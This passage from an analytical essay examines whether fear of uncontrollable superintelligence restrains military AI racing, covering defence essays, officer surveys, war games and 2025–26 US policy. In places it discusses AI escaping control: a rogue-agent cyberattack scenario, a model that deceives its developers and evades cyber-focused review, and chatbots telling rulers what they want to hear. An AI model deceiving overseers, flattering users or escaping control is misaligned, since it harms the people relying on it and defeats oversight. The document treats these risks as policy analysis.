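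Defending against an enemy's AI could create new dangers. *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?*, an opinion piece in the Australian trade publication Defence Connect, argues that the country's National Defence Strategy should cover the risk of powerful AI. Among possible responses, it suggests that the best way to disrupt an enemy's AI might be to remove its restraints so that it no longer serves the enemy. This would deliberately cause the loss of control that other authors fear, and nothing would confine the damage to the enemy.

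### Why they still want to keep up

Zweibelson's 2026 article fits the hypothesis best. He wants what he calls the Free World to win the race, and recommends containing sensitive technology, restricting exports of advanced chips and building critical infrastructure in the United States. Like Aschenbrenner, whom he cites throughout, he wants a lead of a year or two over China to leave time for caution.

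But he also says that fear of a Chinese victory could push the West into "irresponsible and high-risk behaviors", and that the West might win only to get a "ring-side ticket to its own destruction". He doesn't explain how a country could hurry enough to win without becoming reckless. And if rivals have most reason to attack just before a state can use its system, a state that pulls ahead makes itself a target. Export controls avoid part of the problem because they slow the rival down instead of speeding up one's own side, but they would do little to make the rival less afraid.

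His 2023 article is less of a call to race. He wrote that competitors would surely design any new AI system that "our side" did not, resulting in a perpetual arms race. But he presented this as a trap, and mainly wanted armed forces to think harder about what their weapons were leading to.

Rong and Hu end with advice similar to Zweibelson's, though milder. They tell officers to embrace AGI boldly but with caution, study it deeply "so as not to fall behind", strengthen oversight, and guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. They also insist that AI must remain under human control. The article supports the hypothesis only in a mild form, because studying a technology falls well short of racing to build it. In a more fatalistic afterword, the editor, Ye Chaoyang, declares that nobody can halt technological development.

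James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, insists most strongly on speed. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, he argues that any military that has people approve its AI's decisions, or even just supervise them, will lose. He imagines thousands of drone swarms fighting at once, directed by AI agents far faster than any staff officer. If one side slowed down so that a person could intervene, the other would destroy its forces.

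In such a war, the commander would contribute a statement of intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long, which officers and AI would write together beforehand. Once the fighting started, the AI would carry it out alone and rewrite its own software as it learned. Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, but wants systems that can defend a country without waiting for permission.

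Lacey deals with the risk of losing control of a superintelligence in half a sentence, by "assuming such superintelligent systems remain aligned". Yet his plan removes most of the usual protections. Nobody could interrupt the system without risking defeat, and by the end of the first day it would be running untested software. He relies on officers to write orders that a machine cannot misinterpret, which Sullivan thought would need godlike foresight.

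Even if Lacey is right about speed, his argument is about how to fight with AI rather than whether to hurry towards superintelligence. He says his forecast would change little if AGI never arrived, because systems trained only for war could fight in much the same way.

In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall distinguishes the familiar competition with China for economic and military supremacy, which he thinks the United States must dominate, from a race to superintelligence that sets humanity against its own creations. He warns that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". A government would find this advice hard to follow, since both use the same chips and researchers.

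### Safeguards, shared limits and a ban

The other writers fear superintelligence but don't conclude that their country must win. Sullivan asks for a strategy that would define the risks, influence how people use AI where possible, and prepare for a hostile system that nobody controls. He doesn't ask for a halt, because he doubts that the United States could suppress the technology or steer companies away from it. The rivals that worry him are technology companies, whose products and global reach give them some of the power of states, and he doesn't call for beating another country.

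Hopkins explains why armed forces may not slow down even if their leaders accept the danger. Every new network or autonomous weapon is something else a future superintelligence could seize. But a military that cut back on them now would be weaker against ordinary enemies for years, in return for protection against something that doesn't yet exist. He therefore predicts that armed forces will behave as the hypothesis says, but he doesn't recommend it.

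He wants governments to regulate the use and sale of AGI before anyone builds it, because otherwise a private company might make the most important decisions for profit. He also wants research on how commanders could confirm that an order was genuine if an enemy could imitate any voice and alter any message. He proposes studying whether the United States could develop superintelligence jointly with its competitors. He expects closer cooperation to make war less likely, though he presents this as an intuition. A joint project would reduce the fear of coming second, but the countries involved would still have to solve the control problem, and Churchill rejected Bohr's similar idea for the atomic bomb.

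In *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan argues that the United States should cooperate with China. He accepts that either country would become vulnerable if it paused alone, and repeats the view that the United States must win so that AI reflects democratic values. But he thinks the winner's advantage would be brief, and that unrestrained competition could end with an AI that treats people as a threat to its survival.

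His most original argument is that AI could threaten the Chinese government's own survival. AI models tend to give answers that people will approve of, and autocracies already struggle to get honest feedback, so the Communist Party might hear its own opinions repeated back to it until the regime failed. This gives Chinese leaders a selfish reason to be careful even if they never worry about extinction, though a government misleading itself in this way might be slow to notice.

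Prodan also sees a temporary stalemate, because the United States has the chips but lacks the infrastructure, while China has the opposite problem. He hopes the two can agree on rules while it lasts. He says little about how either side would verify that the other was following the rules, apart from suggesting that an AI could keep other AI systems in check.

Des Browne, Britain's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, calls for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 essay for the London defence think tank RUSI. He recalls the scientists who calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. He says that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence, because they see no way to control systems more intelligent than people. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then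 build a coalition for a global ban. At present, Britain's AI Security Institute can test companies' models only if the companies agree.

Browne thinks all governments should be able to accept a ban, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is certain to escape control. But a government that put the risk at 10%, or believed a rival would go ahead anyway, could still expect to gain by building it. Browne doesn't say what the coalition should do if the United States or China refused to join.

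Britain could take his first step without giving up much military advantage, because it is not close to winning the race. It might lose some business, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British ban would therefore be easier to adopt than an American one, but it would be weak evidence that a frontrunner would hold back.

### Counting the texts

A text fits the hypothesis if its author takes the danger of losing control seriously but still wants their own side to keep up or win.

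| Text | Intended readers | Main danger | Advice | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, 2017 | American strategists | Companies build an AI that nobody can control | Define the risks and prepare for them | No |
| Hopkins, 2022 | US defence planners | An adversary's superintelligence | Regulate early, study joint development | Partly |
| Zweibelson, 2023 | Officers | Weapons outgrow their operators | Think further ahead | Partly |
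| Rong and Hu, 2025 | Chinese officers | Surprise attack, loss of control | Study AGI and strengthen oversight | Yes, mildly |
| Zweibelson, 2026 | Western officers and policymakers | A rival's victory, or an AI that turns on its makers | Win the race and contain the technology | Yes |
| Prodan, 2026 | Defence readers | Competition ends in a rogue AI | Agree rules with China | Partly |
| Browne, 2026 | British government | Extinction | Ban superintelligence | No |
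| Lacey, 2026 | American officers | Fighting too slowly | Remove people from the loop | No |
| Salmon and colleagues | Safety specialists | Wrong goals, superintelligence | Add three kinds of control | No |
| Beall | AI and defence specialists | Confusing two races | Win only the ordinary one | Partly |

Lacey counts against the hypothesis for an unusual reason. He wants his side to keep up, but hardly considers that it might lose control.

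The partial cases show that it is more common to hold a narrower belief, that a country would endanger itself by holding back alone. Six of the ten texts suggest this, including Lacey's and both of Zweibelson's. RAND's result about lone pauses is similar. But in RAND's stag hunt, a country should hold back if it trusts its rival enough, and these texts offer little evidence about what a rival would do in return. Writers who think the race is unavoidable mostly just assume how the rival would behave.

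The American authors also differ in a way the hypothesis would not predict. Sullivan, Hopkins and Prodan, all serving officers when they wrote, recommended safeguards, regulation or cooperation. The strongest calls to keep ahead came from Zweibelson, a theorist, and Lacey, a professor. Three officers are far too few to represent a profession, and those who choose to write about superintelligence probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Seven of the ten texts are American and only one is Chinese, so they cannot show whether the two countries' armed forces think alike.

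### Personal opinions and official policy

Very little of this is government policy. Sullivan, Hopkins, Lacey, Browne and Zweibelson all wrote under disclaimers that the views were their own. A war college may publish an essay to start a debate among students, and no commander has to act on it.

The PLA Daily is a partial exception, because its editors check that articles fit military and party positions. The armed forces were evidently willing to print doubts about controlling AGI, though this doesn't mean China's leaders shared them. The article's English translator found no follow-up. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese military writing on AI moved towards practical matters, such as how to buy and use DeepSeek's models and connect them to command systems.

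Western colleges also write a good deal about AI that already exists. A commentary in Parameters, the US Army War College's main journal, urged a "sober and methodical" approach to generative AI, according to the journal's *Winter 2025–26* (2025). The AI articles introduced in its *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) are about teams of people and machines, and whether AI models could pass the college's own course. NATO Defense College's *Preparing for “NATO-mation”* (2019) was an early brief on how the alliance should adapt to AI.

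Officers sometimes hear about larger dangers. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, sent Paul Ingram and Shahar Avin to speak at Britain's Royal College of Defence Studies. Avin introduced existential risks in general, and Ingram talked about making them part of the military's mission, using nuclear weapons as his example.

Some defence scholars think superintelligence is a distraction. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics in Canberra, leads a project on AI and decisions to go to war, with funding from Australia's defence department. In her 2023 ANU lecture, *Before Algorithmic Armageddon*, she argued that the fear of machines escaping control hides a serious problem that already exists. Algorithms recommend targets for drone strikes, and she expects them to have a growing influence on whether states go to war. Her concern overlaps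 with the fear of losing control, however, because a government used to following a machine's advice about war would find it easier to let a more capable one decide.

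## How officers, exercise players and the public weigh the risk

The essays came from people who had chosen to write about AI. Surveys also include officers who haven't written about it, and exercise players have to make decisions as a government or company would.

### What officers will trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Many had served for decades, and the armed forces will choose generals and admirals from among them. He asked about AI in weapons and military planning, not about superintelligence or whether the United States should race or pause. The answers still show how officers feel about handing control to a machine, and whether a rival's progress changes their minds.

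In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment in which each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, such as how accurate the technology was, how many civilians it harmed and which other countries had it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute. That produced more than 800 ratings. The sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

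These features changed the officers' trust most clearly:

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties | Fewest (0–2) | −0.31 |
| Highest accuracy | Moderate accuracy | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

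One officer distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers. Officers were especially wary of full autonomy in systems that carry out strikes.

Officers didn't trust AI more when rivals were using it too, although Lushenko had expected them to. Average trust was about 0.65 whichever other country had the technology. Some officers were less confident in it if China had it, because China might have learned how to counter it. A rival's decision to buy a system is poor evidence that the system works, so an officer could distrust it and still want it. The result therefore doesn't show that officers would ignore a race.

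*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same colleges that measured support as well as trust. Officers read about AI that helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, with either people or machines overseeing it. A comparison group read a description without these details. When machines oversaw AI used for strategic decisions, trust was 18.8% lower than in the comparison group and support was 18.3% lower. When people oversaw it, trust was 10.5% lower.

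Officers supported machine-supervised AI on the battlefield more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike, since their leaders believe that faster targeting will win future wars. Several of the military essays also combine doubt with acceptance. But when a machine would direct the whole war, officers' support fell about as far as their trust. That case is the nearest to superintelligence, so it gives a little reason to think that distrust would restrain officers when they had the most control to lose.

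Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to keep up also tended to trust AI more. This may not contradict the finding that a rival's use made no difference, because Lushenko was now comparing officers who already held different beliefs, and enthusiasm for AI could explain both their trust and their wish to keep up. Officers with more education trusted AI less.

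Younger people may be readier to rely on AI. Nearly 500 cadets in university officer training took Lushenko's survey in November 2023, and they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. But Resnick Samotin (2026) found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, came closer than a similar group of civilians to trusting AI advice only as much as it deserved.

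None of these people set national policy. Their doubts could affect the advice a president receives, but a president who had decided to race could overrule them.

### Crisis exercises

RAND's exercises come closer to the minister's two briefings. Players act as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through a crisis for about two hours. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the organisers. The players included policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of sessions since then in the hundreds.

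Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six sessions of an exercise about a race to AGI. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold of AGI, and asked for direct government support.

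Players who were less worried about threats to humanity than about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

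Fear of the technology therefore led some players to favour restraint. Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side, and players may have held these views before the exercise. The scenario may also have encouraged speed, because it opened with alarming news about a rival rather than a warning that an American system might escape control. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposals would have given AI laboratories access to classified data.

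Another RAND scenario did begin with AI out of control, in a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of it. The players wanted faster ways to analyse such an attack, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. A government could take all of these sensible precautions and still race to develop superintelligence.

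Serving officials have taken part in similar exercises outside the United States. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues put 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in the role of cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten further RAND sessions, with 119 players, but their scenario, a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, was about misuse rather than racing.

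### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, provides a fuller record of people playing out an AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

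Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose policies and research to pursue, and they can keep some of these choices secret. If a team completes the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll normally determines whether it is safe. At least 39 of the games included some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

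The teams usually raced, with governments competing through their companies in most games and directly in a large minority. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, which fits Armstrong's finding that full information can make rivals take fewer safety precautions.

Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each team privately whether it would comply, and could make cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated.

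In almost all games, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy its finished system a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though the players had become more worried as the game went on. They typically began by worrying about privacy and disinformation and moved on to catastrophic risks, and in almost every game somebody championed safety.

Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI. Pausing gave them time to check that their systems were safe, and it often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. The difference fits Tan's model, in which fear has little effect on a country that is ready to deploy and expects its rival to do the same.

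In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Chinese teams sometimes did so because American companies were neglecting safety. These games are evidence against relying on the threat of sabotage, since the leader carried on until it was attacked. But failures of deterrence are easier to notice than successes, because if a leader had quietly slowed down to avoid an attack, the facilitators might not have known why.

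The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several in-game years and agreed on strong verification. Talks that began near the end usually failed. A promise that the losing side would keep its independence also helped, because without it that side might see the leader's success as a threat to its survival. The facilitators came to see a Chinese victory as less bad, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. In the earlier algebra, they lowered their estimate of r, the harm from a rival's victory relative to extinction.

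Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that their account is subjective. The three facilitators helped design the game and write the paper, and they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also give each team its own way to win. Players know the game will end in a few hours, so they have little reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises, and a bad dice roll harms nobody. A real president might be much more cautious. Players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, but most of them were European or North American, so this is weak evidence about how Beijing would behave.

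### Experiments with a private risk

Experiments can measure behaviour more precisely because every pair plays by the same rules and the researchers record every move. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people took more risks after a rival had done so. A maximum risk of 90% deterred them no more than a maximum risk of 60%.

The design may partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who drew got 50 each. The risk of losing everything rose with how often a player chose the unsafe move, and reached its maximum only if the player chose it every time. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe move was enough to win all 100 units. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that move carried a 10% risk of losing everything if the maximum was 90%, and about 7% if it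 was 60%. Doubling the winnings was worth either risk, so even a careful player might have treated the two versions alike.

Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict who would choose unsafe moves. People who began with an unsafe move were more likely to choose unsafe moves later. If governments behave similarly, a cautious leader may not stay cautious for long against a reckless rival. But most participants were playing for small sums over the internet, with no voters or advisers to answer to.

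Nobody seems to have directly tested whether shared danger makes rivals hold back by running an experiment in which players race and one player's unsafe moves could ruin both. Researchers would need to vary the size of the danger and see whether people held back more as it grew. They could also let some pairs check on each other and leave others to guess. For now, the idea that a large enough shared danger would make rivals hold back rests mainly on models and a few historical cases.

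### Public opinion and the mention of a rival

A 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, cited by Lushenko, found that mentioning foreign competition in a question can increase public support for developing and using autonomous weapons. Support also rose if the weapons would protect soldiers. But Lushenko's own 2024 research found that competition made no difference to support for the trade in drones, so the effect may depend on the technology.

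The public's answers also differ from the officers'. Earlier research found that regulation had little effect on public support for AI, whereas it increased the officers' trust. The officers were not swayed by a rival's use of the technology. These studies asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat military and public opinion as interchangeable.

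Polls about superintelligence need even more care, because answers may depend on whether people assume China would stop too. Suppose one poll asks whether the United States should stop developing superintelligence until it is safe, and another asks whether it should stop even if China continues. Someone who thinks the race is a stag hunt could consistently answer yes to the first, imagining that both countries would stop, and no to the second. If respondents reasoned this way, a large majority for stopping in the first poll would show support for a mutual pause but not for a unilateral one.

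A poll that only finds widespread fear of losing control doesn't show what voters would accept if China kept developing superintelligence. It also isn't enough to ask whether the United States should stay ahead of China without mentioning the harm that might result. Many people probably want both safety and a lead. To find out which matters more to them, a pollster would have to tell them what China was doing and whether anyone could verify it, and then make them choose.

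Even a clear majority might not change policy. In Intelligence Rising, AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and then only near the end. In some games, governments that acted firmly on safety early turned to other goals later. Public pressure helped bring about the 1963 nuclear test ban, but fallout from tests was already doing harm. To support a pause in AI, voters would have to give up benefits they can see in order to avoid a disaster that hasn't happened.

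## What the United States has done

American presidents, officials and lawmakers have faced these choices outside the games since at least 2023. At each step, some people in Washington warned about China and others about losing control of AI. The table lists the main decisions and proposals, with the concern that seems to best explain each.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Effect on development | Main concern |
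|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden makes developers report safety tests | Slight brake | Misuse, loss of control |
| November 2024 | A commission proposes a crash programme for AGI | Faster | China |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Faster | Regulation |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Faster | American dominance |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of a powerful chip to China | Helps the rival | Trade |
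| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Faster military adoption | Rival armed forces |
| February–August 2026 | Pentagon punishes Anthropic, then partly relents | Mixed | Who limits military use |
| June 2026 | Voluntary testing before release | Slight brake | Cyberattack |
| June–July 2026 | Government makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Brake for 19 days | Security |
| September 2026 | Accord with AI companies | Probably a slight brake | Safety in general |

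### How loss of control entered policy and left it

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their safety tests, but it didn't require them to stop development. Its definition of a potentially dangerous model covered those that could help with biological weapons or powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on the use of AI in defence and intelligence. A month later he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

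That same November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for a race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model because it continued after the German threat that had justified it turned out not to be real.

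Congress doesn't have to follow the commission's advice, and the US government has left it to private companies to build AGI. The closest it has to a crash programme is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. President Donald Trump launched the mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and with it a rule that named loss of control as a danger. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful" and lists Trump's December 2025 order to protect AI companies from differing state laws. The complaint was about the burden on industry and did not rest on any finding that the danger was small.

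The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. In the foreword, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" global dominance. The plan aims to speed up private innovation and build more infrastructure, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

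But this race is looser than the one in the formal models. The White House reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and software than its rival, without getting any closer to superintelligence.

In a short passage on control, the White House also conceded in the plan that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research programme on how models work inside and how to control them, on the grounds that armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. Some concern about control therefore affected policy, but only by adding research, without requiring anyone to slow down.

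### The Pentagon's hurry

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that refers to "the AI arms race" and aims to create an "AI-first" force. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the memorandum's plans for AI to support everything from campaign design to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

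Hegseth also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He may have used "alignment" to mean agreement between offices rather than the goals of AI systems. Either way, he was asking staff to give up some caution for speed because rivals were moving fast, which strategists call racing.

However, he mostly wanted faster adoption of AI that companies had already built. American fears about China are similar. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as presenting Beijing's aim as displacing the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, which a country could do without having a superintelligence.

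The Pentagon's safeguards have not kept up. In 2022 it put one office in charge of overseeing responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers the same review, in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects don't always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely. The projects the GAO surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage. The Pentagon struggles to oversee even these narrow systems, so it is badly placed to judge a far more capable one.

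In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee is to study where the technology is heading, what rivals are doing and how the department should govern such systems. It is a planning body, so it shows that lawmakers take AGI seriously, but not whether they would act on the fear of falling behind rivals or the fear of the technology's risks.

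### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's biggest dispute about control of AI in 2026 was with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic first asked for 25 pages of restrictions on military use of its models, then cut them to two conditions, according to *US AI arms race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. The conditions were that the military not use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

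The Pentagon would not put either condition in writing. It insisted on "any lawful use", a standard that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) criticised for exposing American companies to legal uncertainty. Anthropic's position is easy to sympathise with, but there is also a reasonable case for the Pentagon's, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company that decides which weapons the government may have.

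Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, a response that went well beyond finding another supplier. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned in a statement reported by Common Dreams whether "careful analysis or political considerations" lay behind the order. According to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), Democratic senator Chris Coons called the demand for "complete obedience" chilling.

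The Pentagon also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, under a law meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Defence, business and technology leaders objected in a letter of 5 March, published in *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). By 25 March the administration had made the designation anyway. Senator Mark Warner's office called the designation unprecedented.

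Competitors soon replaced the company that had refused some military work on principle. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). One aim, quoted in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), was to "augment warfighter decision-making". What happened to the company that refused may discourage others from doing the same.

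In mid-July the US Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of litigation could change this again. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic system that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. NSA officials said repairing flaws in American military systems would be much harder without it. They were also using it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament", according to *US AI arms race*.

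The dispute was over who may set limits on using AI. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons does relate to loss of control, because a weapon is harder to stop if no person has to approve its actions. But neither side proposed building less capable systems, and the fear of falling behind made even a politically motivated ban hard to maintain.

### Testing models before release

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on the security of advanced AI. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump said that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Aschenbrenner had wanted to use part of the lead to work on safety, but Trump gave protecting it as a reason not to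 sign the order.

He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release.

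The executive order mainly addresses the danger of cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities determine whether the framework covers it. A model that was only moderately good at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers might therefore escape review.

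The two dangers overlap. An AI system trying to escape would probably need to break into other computers, so a test of its hacking ability gives some evidence of how much harm it could do if it escaped, but very little evidence of whether it would try.

The government soon went beyond invitations. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims licensing.

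The US government took the country's best models off the market for 19 days, which a government concerned only with speed would not have done. This was restraint, but there is little evidence that fear of losing control caused it. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, so their use suggests the government was worried about who might use the models. In August, Senator Mark Warner's office complained of "haphazard" responses to the Anthropic and OpenAI models and of opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security.

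That same month, officials discussed reviews of new models with company executives. They listed risks involving biological weapons, classified American systems and the communications networks linked to nuclear weapons. The reviews exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. One executive asked why, since open models can also be dangerous and many Chinese developers release them. The exemption would be hard to defend if officials feared AI escaping its developers' control, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

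Outsiders can't easily check what the government is testing for. On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the AI testing framework. In early November the administration was still refusing, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass, but harder to justify keeping the rules secret. A secret framework also can't reassure Beijing that the United States is being careful.

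### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence about its cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

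This account comes from Lillis and Cohen's CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), by way of Schuler. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. One called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Later coverage, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeats CNN's account without adding witnesses. The story is detailed and plausible, but all the public evidence for it comes from those four people.

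*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an essay for The Intercept, made the case better known. Biddle thinks the AI industry is so absorbed in imaginary disasters that it ignored a real one, and that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes too far. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. American intelligence had made much the same mistake without using a chatbot, and the dispute ended peacefully. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous than that inspection, but still a long way from nuclear war.

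The chatbot answered a question badly and people nearly acted on the answer, but no one lost control of an AI system. AI seems to have made a guess more convincing, because the report's familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence. That could worsen the problem of false alarms in deterrence by sabotage, because a hurried analyst could produce a false report about a Chinese data centre as easily as one about a Chinese ship.

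The clearest response came from Congress, where Warner, Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for independent investigations of this incident and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated maps. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also criticised the administration for revoking Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and for treating safeguards as obstacles to speed. When CNN published its story, the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI output. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted one since.

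### Calls for a slowdown, and the answers

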